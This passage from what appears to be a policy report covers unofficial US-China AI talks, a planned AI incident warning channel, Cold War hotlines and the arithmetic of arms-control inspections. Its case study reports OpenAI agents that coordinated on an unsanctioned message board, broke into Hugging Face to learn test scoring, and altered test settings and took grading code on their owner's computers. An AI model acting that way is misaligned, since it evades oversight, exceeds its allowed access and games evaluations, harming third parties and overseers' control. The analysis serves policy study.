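| Military AI (met in Thailand in May 2024) | Track 2 | Took up AI around 2018 | Former officials and technical experts | Draft standards for testing weapons |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (Safe AI Forum) | Track 2, with several countries | October 2023 | AI scientists and governance experts | Signed statements, including "red lines" |
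| Digital economy (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund) | Track 2 | Held its eighth round in October 2025 | Former officials, scholars and industry experts | Joint recommendations |
| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue (Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department) | Track 1.5 | October 2023 | Chinese officials and scholars, American business and policy figures | News releases |

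Smaller series of talks overlap with these. In December 2025, for example, a Chinese think tank and a British mediation group held their third meeting on nuclear weapons and AI in Beijing, according to CUSEF (2025), a Hong Kong foundation that supported the meeting.

### Which talks include officials

The Track 1.5 Dialogue first met by video in October 2023, and about 30 people attended the second round in Beijing in June 2024, according to China Daily (2024). About 40 people attended the third round on 25 August 2026. Newsgd's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* lists staff of Chinese government departments among the participants, and the head of the Chinese Communist Party's International Department gave the keynote speech. The Americans it mentions came from business and policy circles. If no serving American officials attended, the US government had to rely on what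 the American participants told it afterwards.

The talks covered AI, trade, healthcare and food security. The day before, Wang Huning, one of the Chinese Communist Party's top leaders, met the American delegates. China Daily (2026) reported that the US side had agreed to act on the "consensus" of building a relationship of strategic stability and to guard against the risks of AI. This is a Chinese account of what the Americans said, in which they endorse a phrase that the Chinese government uses for its own policy.

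Reports often fail to distinguish clearly between Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, an American participant recalls a remark by "a Chinese official", although the series is Track 2. Tsinghua's published list of its team for the Brookings talks ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", so outsiders cannot be sure that none of the participants are officials.

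### The scientists' red lines

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, all prominent computer scientists, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The group had met five times by April 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed limits that no AI system should cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists them:

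- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- acting to increase its own power unduly
- substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

The scientists wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to let foreign companies into their markets only if an international audit found the companies' home rules strict enough. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that they also presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". At a later meeting in Venice, participants proposed an international body that could eventually set standards for verification, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement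 on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

In London in April 2026, the scientists wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Some models had therefore probably already crossed the 2024 red line on cyberattacks, which was defined by what a system is able to do. The international audit still did not exist.

The London statement dealt mainly with people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), says that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. It also calls for a legal compact, not just voluntary promises, on when developers must test a model and delay its release. The American executive order that followed in June was voluntary.

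### Recommendations from the digital-economy talks

The digital-economy participants met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, while Trump and Xi were meeting in South Korea. Their joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025), describes unofficial talks as often "the only functioning venue" for complex technology issues. It recommends official talks on AI safety that focus on making the two countries' tests comparable, and a separate dialogue in which leading laboratories and safety experts would discuss loss of control.

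The participants also identified a translation problem. The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) can mean safety or security. Americans who discuss AI security usually mean weapons, hacking and loss of control, so the two governments could agree to cooperate on anquan and expect different things.

Another recommendation is that neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. Such a promise would conflict with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects keeps the peace. It would also be hard to check, because a victim may not know who attacked or even that an attack caused the fault.

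The same document asks for looser controls on chips for civilian use and easier visas for Chinese scholars. Industry experts had reason to raise these issues, but including them makes it harder for the two governments to accept the safety recommendations separately from the trade ones.

### The talks in Thailand

The military series met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop did not name the convener. The American participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

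In one exercise, an AI-controlled weapon from one imaginary country killed a pilot from another. The weapon's owner said the algorithm had made a mistake. Participants realised that no one would believe this, because a government that had fired on purpose would offer the same excuse. The explanation would be credible only if the owner had already shown how it tested its weapons. The Americans therefore wanted standards for testing and for investigating accidents, including a rule that a weapon stays out of service until its owner has fixed the fault.

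In one uncomfortable exchange about acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested that a weapon need only be 75% safe and put the toll at "one dead American". An American who was there thought it might have been a joke.

The American team met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to brief them afterwards. One participant assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, and welcomed it as a quick way to get their arguments to the Chinese government.

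### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

In July 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at a conference in Beijing. Brookings then proposed a dialogue to Fu Ying, the centre's chair and a former vice foreign minister. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, describes how the dialogue began in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The first round took place that October, and 14 rounds had been held by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute have helped pay for the dialogue.

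Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, has led the American team. The Chinese team has included two retired senior colonels and a scholar from CICIR, the institute behind the earlier cyber talks.

1. Privacy: the teams published nothing for the first few years. They met in third countries, with time for dinners and private conversations, and moved online during the pandemic.
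2. Memos: before the early rounds, each team wrote down how it understood a subject and sent this to the other.
3. Terms: a working group compared what each country meant by words such as "autonomy".
4. Scenarios: the teams discussed imaginary crises and later acted them out.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. If American officials believe that Chinese developers do not understand the dangers, they may expect China to deploy unsafe weapons early and feel pressure to do the same. The memos weakened this argument for rushing. However, they showed what Chinese scholars understood, and the Chinese armed forces may understand the dangers differently.

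#### Two glossaries

The dialogue's best-known product is a set of definitions that each team wrote separately and the two teams then compared, though it is often called a common glossary. By February 2023, the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two teams had reached a joint interpretation of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). The first glossaries came out in August 2024.

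Later additions dealt with the risks of AI. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 such terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American definition of "catastrophic risk" in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) covers events that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The FRONTIER Act, the American bill on large AI developers, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An official who promised to report "catastrophic" incidents would have very different duties under the two definitions.

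The glossaries are unofficial and do not bind either government. They still help negotiators see where the two sides mean different things by the same word before they use it in a joint text.

#### Scenarios

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the exercises. The early ones were simple hypothetical cases, and later ones put Americans and Chinese on the same team. She wrote the accidents so that either country could have caused them, which let participants discuss the danger without defending their governments.

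The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone stressed the need to keep humans in control. But people playing a game with foreign colleagues have little reason to say anything else, so their agreement is weak evidence of what either army would do under pressure.

#### The essays on non-state actors

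In a 2026 collection of essays, American and Chinese participants considered how to keep terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, makes three proposals:

- common safety guidelines, so that an attacker refused by an American model cannot simply switch to a Chinese one
- exchanges of information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of what they asked
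- emergency channels, in case an attacker makes an attack on one country look as if it came from the other

The guidelines would work poorly for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. Exchanging examples would also be delicate, because the recipient could learn how to build a weapon from a prompt that nearly produced one. The emergency channel is the easiest of the three, and the two governments agreed to set one up in September 2026.

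Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's ideas but doubts they are enough, because biology laboratories and computers are much harder to monitor than nuclear facilities. Two Chinese participants also replied. Qi Haotian favours small steps, such as parallel safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and warns against rules that hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng argues that agreements between two countries will fail if attackers can use models from a third, and wants the United Nations involved.

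An earlier collection, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson), was about crises caused by military AI. In it, Kahl suggests that the armed forces exchange their testing procedures, but not the code, and notify each other of exercises that use AI.

### Did the talks shape Geneva and Lima?

The strongest evidence concerns the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024. Seven months earlier, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the two teams already agreed that humans must make the final decision to use these weapons. Kahl later said the participants were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle.

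The timing is consistent with the dialogue having contributed to the agreement, but most of the people who credit the dialogue took part in it or funded it. The Biden administration needed no persuading, because it had already promised in its 2022 nuclear strategy to keep a human "in the loop". If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably by showing officials in Beijing that the agreement's wording was safe to accept. No Chinese official has publicly confirmed this.

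MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva meeting. An anonymous participant in the Thailand series similarly claimed that Biden and Xi would probably not have put AI on their agenda in 2023 without Track 2 talks. Officials do need help getting comfortable with complicated subjects, and few others were providing it.

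The unofficial meetings may have laid some groundwork, but the Geneva talks still went badly. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who directs Brookings' China centre, called them "shambolic" in a 2026 Brookings podcast and blamed the mismatch in expectations on poor diplomatic preparation. After five years of unofficial meetings, some experts knew what the other side wanted, but either they did not tell the delegations or the delegations did not act on it.

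### Kimmel's poll of experts

Kimmel's 2026 poll found seven former US officials less hopeful than six participants in unofficial AI talks. It also indicates which topics could be workable in an official dialogue. The former officials had taken part in official dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden. Both groups rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress, and on value in reducing serious risks.

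Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, these subjects were among the leaders:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- controls on models to prevent biological misuse
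- non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The former officials therefore gave three of the four topics no better than even odds of success. These topics rank highly partly because success would matter so much, which makes them worth trying but doesn't make quick results more likely.

The poll is a useful record of informed opinion, but its averages are sensitive to individual answers. If one of the seven officials had given a topic a 4 instead of a 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3, possibly enough to move it past the halfway mark. Some of the topics came from a paper on promising subjects for US-China talks. No Chinese officials took part, although progress depends on them as much as on the Americans.

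It is also unclear which group was right. The officials may have been too pessimistic after years of failed talks, or the others too optimistic because they had never had to get an agreement through two bureaucracies. Either way, Kimmel advises the governments to start with low-effort exchanges of information about shared threats, and to bring in outside experts while keeping the decisions for themselves.

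### What each side wants to discuss

Chinese and American participants agree most about non-state actors. Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to aisafetychina. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, considers misuse by non-state actors the best place to start and proposes voluntary lists of cyber activities that both countries would treat as unacceptable. Singer, at Carnegie, makes a similar case for talks, arguing that a model built in either country can cause harm anywhere.

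Xiao's agenda is broader than most American ones. It includes faulty AI systems, for which a joint technical group could compare tests and incident reports. It also includes social problems such as children's safety and lost jobs, which Xiao expects to be the least sensitive topics. Discussing them would be an easy way to show goodwill, though talks about jobs would do little to prevent a military crisis.

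In a July 2026 Brookings commentary on urgent AI risks, MacCarthy and Schonander propose a narrower exchange on cyber threats, weapons and reliability. They would leave out export controls, policy on open-source models and Chinese access to American ones. Xiao does not ask to negotiate over chips in the dialogue either, but wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. American officials could see this as a concession they must make in order to talk.

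The two sides differ more over military AI. In 2024 the Brookings team wanted official talks to cover it, including how to prevent unintended escalation. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar in the same dialogue, advises building on agreed principles "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". Sun would first ask other nuclear powers to adopt the Lima principle and leave questions about other weapons to Track 2. An American participant in the Thailand series described the same Chinese preference for general principles and said working through cases had begun to change it.

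Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing an agenda for the renewed official dialogue, which let the United States propose most of the subjects. Such direct criticism is unusual from a Chinese scholar with access to officials, and it suggests that unofficial Chinese proposals do not necessarily represent the government's position.

### Do the talks mainly benefit Beijing?

Kimmel describes the case made by critics in Washington, though he disagrees with their conclusion. They argue that China can gain from talks without giving anything up. They say long negotiations delay American action while China catches up, and make the Chinese government look responsible. The two sides may also sign a text that they understand differently. For example, Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI may be as much about protecting China's technology from foreigners as about protecting users. Critics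 add that China was slow to keep earlier promises on hacking and trade, and that Chinese companies have copied the abilities of American models by training on their answers.

The Track 1.5 Dialogue gives the critics some support, because Chinese media could report American agreement with Beijing's language while the published accounts mention no specific Chinese commitment on AI. The argument that talks delay US action is weaker, because the US government tightened its chip rules shortly before the Shenzhen summit and the meeting went ahead. Talks could still discourage a future administration from acting.

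Edelman, of the Brookings team, replies to sceptics that governments are free to ignore the ideas unofficial talks produce. This limits what both Beijing and Washington can gain from them. The exchange of knowledge is harder to judge, since Chinese experts probably learn something useful when Americans explain how they test weapons. If this leads to a Chinese weapon that makes fewer mistakes, American pilots would be safer in a peacetime encounter but in more danger in a war.

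Some former US officials defend dialogue on openly competitive grounds. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites Jeannette Chu, once the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who said that talks help Washington see where Chinese AI is going. Chu asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese experts who read it a reason to say less at the next meeting.

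## A channel for warning of AI incidents

At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel for their governments to tell each other about AI incidents. If an American model got out of control and damaged a Chinese network, for example, a quick and believable message might stop Chinese officials from treating the damage as an attack. Tsinghua CISS has warned that AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". The governments have published very little about how the channel would work, but earlier warning systems give some idea of what it needs.

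### What the governments have said

Bessent called the channel a "notification mechanism" when he proposed it in New York on 20 September, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. He presented it as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Chinese officials did not say that day whether they accepted it. The presidents announced the channel at the end of that week.

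A week later, Bessent still spoke of a notification process as something he planned to propose, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). Most likely, the presidents had agreed to have a channel and left its rules for later. On 10 November, Bessent said the US expected to set up a direct channel so that either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is open.

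Chinese descriptions are even shorter. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) has one sentence on the channel. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent's talks in New York also covered uncontrolled AI agents (agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own). The two governments may therefore expect the channel to carry different kinds of messages.

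| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who staffs the channel? | Bessent and He Lifeng discussed the proposal | The office on each side, its hours and its technical experts |
| What triggers a message? | A "serious" incident involving a country's own models | A definition and a deadline |
| What must follow? | Nothing | Any duty to reply, share records or answer questions |

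A reporting rule that covers only a country's own models would miss some incidents. In the *Axios Show* interview that Brown reported, Bessent mentioned a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. An American company that receives such data may know about the leak before anyone in Beijing does. Under a better rule, whichever side detects an incident would report it.

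The last official AI channel, which began in Geneva in 2024, did not survive the change of US administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. The new channel also depends on a few senior people, and Bessent's department has no special expertise in AI failures.

The US government is unlikely to accept strong duties to follow up. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

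### The six steps of a warning

1. Detection: someone has to notice that a system is behaving dangerously and identify it. This requires records of what each agent does and people or software to monitor them. Detection fails if the agents are working somewhere their owner does not monitor, or if the victim notices first and cannot tell whose they are.
2. Decision to notify: the company tells its government, and an official decides whether to tell the other one. Both need a threshold, a deadline and someone with authority at three in the morning. The 72-hour limit in the FRONTIER Act, still a bill, is slow when agents can break into a network much faster.
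3. Content: the message should identify the system, when the incident began, what it has affected and how the owner is trying to stop it. A form agreed in both languages would prevent some misunderstandings. A vague message is useless, but a very detailed one could show the recipient how to repeat the attack.
4. Authentication: the recipient has to know that the message came from the other government and not from a hacker or an AI system imitating an official. The two sides can exchange secret keys in advance and test the line regularly. This step fails if someone steals the keys or if the incident disables the network that carries the channel.
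5. The recipient's check: technicians compare the message with records from the affected network. They cannot do this if the message never reaches them. In January 1995 Norway told the Russian government about a scientific rocket launch, but the notice did not get to the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack.
6. Follow-up: the sender provides updates, answers questions and confirms when the danger is over. Experts from both sides can later review what went wrong. A political quarrel can end this contact before the review is finished.

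A warning has to get through every step. If each one works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 74% of the time:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

If officials decide to notify in only 40% of cases, the figure drops to about 31%. Perfecting the other five steps would then raise it only to 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show why better encryption would do little for a channel that officials are reluctant to use.

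Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body to prepare for these steps. It would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. This structure would put the people who understand the models in contact before a crisis, but it would also give more people a chance to delay a message.

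### Cold War hotlines and warning agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It carried written messages by teleprinter, which reduced the risk of mishearing or hasty translation. Each side wrote in its own language and encrypted its messages with single-use tapes. Operators tested the line every hour.

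In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in the eastern Mediterranean. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet forces in the area might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war between Israel and its neighbours. They could also check the message against what the aircraft did next.

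The hotline agreement left each leader to decide when to write. The US–Soviet accidents agreement of September 1971 required each government to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon had to try to make it harmless. Each side also had to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war.

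Two features of the 1971 agreement would suit AI. A government had to report some things it detected even if it did not know who was responsible, and if its own weapon was involved in an incident, it had to try to make the weapon harmless as well as report the incident. But the agreement dealt with events that officials could recognise fairly easily, whereas an AI incident may look like an ordinary software fault for days.

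In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Permanent staff exchanged routine notices around the clock, such as those about missile tests and treaty inspections. Between 2011 and 2023, they exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone. Exchanging routine notices keeps the equipment working and makes an unusual message easier to recognise.

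In 2013 the US and Russian governments agreed to use the centres for questions about serious cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration reportedly used them in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering with American election systems, and received a noncommittal reply. Officials could reliably deliver the complaint over the line, but they could not use it to establish who was responsible or force an answer.

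| Arrangement | Who uses it | Duty to send messages | Main weakness for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | National leaders | None | Leaders may learn of an incident too late |
| 1971 accidents agreement | Both governments | Yes, for certain nuclear risks | Its triggers are easier to recognise than a runaway AI system |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Permanent staff | Yes, under other agreements | Staff need rules on what to send |
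| US–China Defense Telephone Link | Defence ministers and senior officers | None | Either side can refuse a call |

### The Defense Telephone Link and the 2023 balloon

The American and Chinese defence ministries set up the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. Its best-known failure came in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. The Chinese government said it was a civilian weather airship blown off course. American officials called it a spy balloon, and a US fighter shot it down on 4 February.

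Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, Kimmel writes. China's defence ministry later said that American behaviour had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation. The refusal was therefore political, not technical. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

The United States and China also disagreed about whether the balloon's flight was accidental or intentional. American officials later concluded that it carried surveillance equipment but that the wind had probably pushed it off its planned route. If so, China's explanation was partly true. The explanation had little effect because it came after the Pentagon had announced the balloon, and China published no flight records to support it.

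The comparison with AI depends on whether the caller is the victim. In 2023 the United States was calling about a balloon in its own airspace, and Chinese officials could expect a complaint. US officials might again get no answer if a Chinese model were attacking an American company. Beijing would have a stronger reason to answer a US warning that an American model was attacking a Chinese company, because the message might help it stop the damage.

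Written messages would help somewhat, since they arrive even if the recipient does not want to talk. But they would not remove a deeper Chinese objection to crisis channels. Some Chinese analysts compare such channels to a seat belt that encourages reckless driving, because they think the United States would operate more boldly near China if it expected to talk its way out of an accident. An American laboratory could similarly take more risks in testing if it knew its government had a way to apologise.

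Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful about regular meetings. They cite the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998, and argue that such talks can last if they are narrow, regular and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime talks, among others, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The maritime talks resumed in 2024.

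The US–Russian centres did better under similar strain. They kept exchanging New START notices for a year after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would still give notice of missile launches. Routine notices are easier to continue during a dispute than meetings because officials do not have to be seen together. This is a reason to build the AI channel around permanent staff and frequent small messages, and to keep it separate from the wider dialogue.

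A separate channel still needs clear rules for when to use it rather than the crisis links between the two armed forces. If a runaway AI agent broke into the network of a Chinese shipyard that builds both ferries and warships, American officials would have to decide which line to use. If they sent different messages on each, Chinese officials would be less likely to believe either.

### The Hugging Face break-in

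In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The next month, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

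Both companies were American, so the US government did not have to convince a rival that the attack was an accident. It might have had to if the agents had instead broken into a Chinese platform that also hosted models and tests.

#### What Beijing would have seen

The Chinese company would probably have noticed the intrusion first. Its security staff would have seen hundreds of intruders working in parallel and sharing what they learned, which would have looked like an organised campaign. If they had traced the traffic to OpenAI, Chinese officials would have known that OpenAI worked with the US government and that the NSA was developing a secret benchmark for hacking by AI models. The officials might reasonably have suspected that the test was a cover story.

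The intrusion could also have been an accident, and Chinese officials would have had some evidence for this. The intruders would have searched for scoring rules and test files, which are of little use to a spy agency, and might have ignored more valuable customer data. But an intelligence service could choose its targets to make an intrusion look accidental, and Chinese officials would not have known whether the intruders had copied other files without leaving a trace.

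An early message from Washington could have explained the pattern before Chinese officials settled on a theory. But the agents were using a message board that OpenAI had not approved. A company that does not know what its agents are doing cannot warn its government, and the government then cannot warn anyone else. A first message sent after a Chinese accusation would have looked like an excuse.

#### Which records could have proved an accident

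| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | Why someone might doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the test | OpenAI | Whether staff chose the Chinese company as a target | Staff could write innocent instructions afterwards |
| Logs of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | How the agents found the company and what they wanted from it | OpenAI could remove entries, and written reasoning may not reflect what drove a model's behaviour |
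| Messages between agents | OpenAI | Whether the plan came from the agents or from a person | A person could have posted as an agent |
| Staff access records | OpenAI | Who started, saw or stopped the attack | They would miss orders given by telephone |
| Network logs | The Chinese company | What the intruders did and when | Intruders may have deleted some |

The best evidence would be a close match between the two companies' logs. OpenAI would find it hard to invent actions for 700 agents and have them agree, second by second, with records it had never seen. A match would prove that the agents had carried out the attack. To show that no one had ordered it, investigators would still need the instructions, the agents' messages and the staff records.

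Evidence that the agents also acted against their owner would help show that the incident was not a deliberate attack. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). A government using the agents as a weapon would have little reason to want them to do this, although it could stage such an episode.

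METR's report took weeks, and Chinese officials might have had to decide on a response within days. They might also have distrusted an American investigator. A workable procedure would therefore start with a few facts that the victim could check within hours and then move to a fuller investigation that included Chinese experts. OpenAI would have good reasons to limit that investigation, because the logs could reveal hacking methods and the abilities of unreleased models.

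If the Chinese government had accepted proof that the attack was an accident, it could still have blamed the United States for letting a company run such a dangerous test. The dispute would then have been about negligence and compensation, which are easier to settle than an accusation of deliberate attack.

### Why a government might hide, invent or ignore an incident

Reporting an incident can reveal a secret model, embarrass a government and invite sanctions. Let R be the cost of reporting it and T the larger cost if the other government discovers that it was hidden. If q is the probability of discovery, a government that considers only these costs reports the incident when

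q × T > R

If R is 20 and T is 50, a country reports an incident once q, the chance that foreigners will find out, is above 40%. For a break-in at a foreign company, q is well above that threshold because the victim will probably notice. It is below the threshold when a model nearly escapes from a Chinese or American laboratory, since no foreigner is likely to find out. The channel would then carry reports of visible damage but miss the close calls that could help both countries prevent such damage.

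Governments could lower R by promising to keep reports confidential and not to use them as grounds for sanctions. The risk of lawsuits gives companies a separate reason to stay silent. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company that fears lawsuits may wait for its lawyers before reporting an incident, even to its own government.

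False warnings can also be useful to the sender. A government could launch a deliberate attack and blame it on a runaway agent, or invent a threat to see which networks its rival rushes to protect. Accepting every claim of an accident would give attackers an excuse, but honest governments would have no reason to send warnings if the recipient rejected them all.

Officials may also ignore a true warning because they suspect a trick, or because they have received so many trivial messages that they no longer read them carefully. Agreed levels of urgency would reduce this overload, provided neither side marked everything as urgent. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) reported that some experts thought designated communication protocols could help the two countries manage crises, but that mistrust stood in the way.

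The sender can also make a warning more credible by sharing information an attacker would want to keep secret. In the imagined attack on a Chinese company, the US government could pass on a list of every account the agents had taken over, including ones the company had not yet found. The company could check the list at once and close the accounts, so the warning would be useful even to officials who doubted its explanation. An attacker might disclose only some of the accounts, but it would still lose access to those.

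An attacker would also lose money by paying for the damage and lose the use of the model by suspending it. Stopping the agents quickly is weaker evidence of innocence, because someone who ordered the attack could stop it too.

Laboratories could make their logs harder to falsify by sending a short digital fingerprint of each day's records to an outside body. Changing even one character would produce a different fingerprint, so investigators could later tell whether anyone had edited the records. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the contents, so they are safe to share with a rival. They cannot show that the original log was complete, and a laboratory has to start sending them before it knows anything will go wrong.

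## What inspections have required in arms control

A government can check a warning about a runaway AI system against what is happening on its own networks. It cannot check a promise this way, because the evidence of a broken promise would be in the other country's laboratories and data centres. Treaties on missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear material address this problem by letting inspectors in.

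### The parts of an inspection regime

1. Declaration: each government lists what the treaty covers, such as its missiles and the bases where it keeps them.
2. Baseline visit: soon after the treaty takes effect, inspectors go to the declared sites and confirm the starting numbers.
3. Routine inspection: inspectors return to declared sites, often at short notice, to look for changes. Most treaties limit the number of visits.
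4. Challenge inspection: a government asks for a visit to a place it finds suspicious, which may not be on the list. If access takes too long, the host can remove the evidence. If access is too easy, rivals can use the visits to look for unrelated secrets.
5. Managed access: the host protects those unrelated secrets by covering equipment, switching off screens or letting inspectors choose only a few rooms. A cover can also hide a violation.
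6. Dispute procedure: a joint commission or an international council discusses findings that the host has not explained. It can rarely force a government to do anything.

Critics of arms control particularly question how governments respond when inspectors find a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until 2019.

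### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything on it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. If a government declares 500 chips in a data centre and inspectors count 500, they have confirmed that the entry is correct, but not whether the government left out another data centre.

In September 2017, international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied responsibility.

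Random visits work well for checking that a list is correct. Suppose N sites are on the list, k of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit n. The probability that they visit at least one of the violating sites is

1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If there are 40 declared sites, two violations and ten visits, the result is

1 − C(38, 10) / C(40, 10) = 1 − (30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 44%

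After four independent rounds, the chance of having found at least one violation rises to

1 − 0.56⁴ ≈ 90%

This assumes that a visit to a violating site always reveals the violation. If it does so only half the time, the figures fall to about 24% for one round and 66% for four. The rounds are independent only if inspectors choose from all 40 sites each time. They could instead visit ten new sites each round and cover the whole list, but a cheating government could then move its secret work to sites they had already visited.

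If neither violating site is on the list, inspectors have no chance of finding them by visiting declared sites, however many they visit. To find undeclared sites, governments need satellites, spies, defectors or records of a country's purchases, and then a right to visit the suspected sites.

### How five inspection systems worked

| Agreement | What inspectors could see | Visits allowed | Caught or missed |
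|---|---|---|---|
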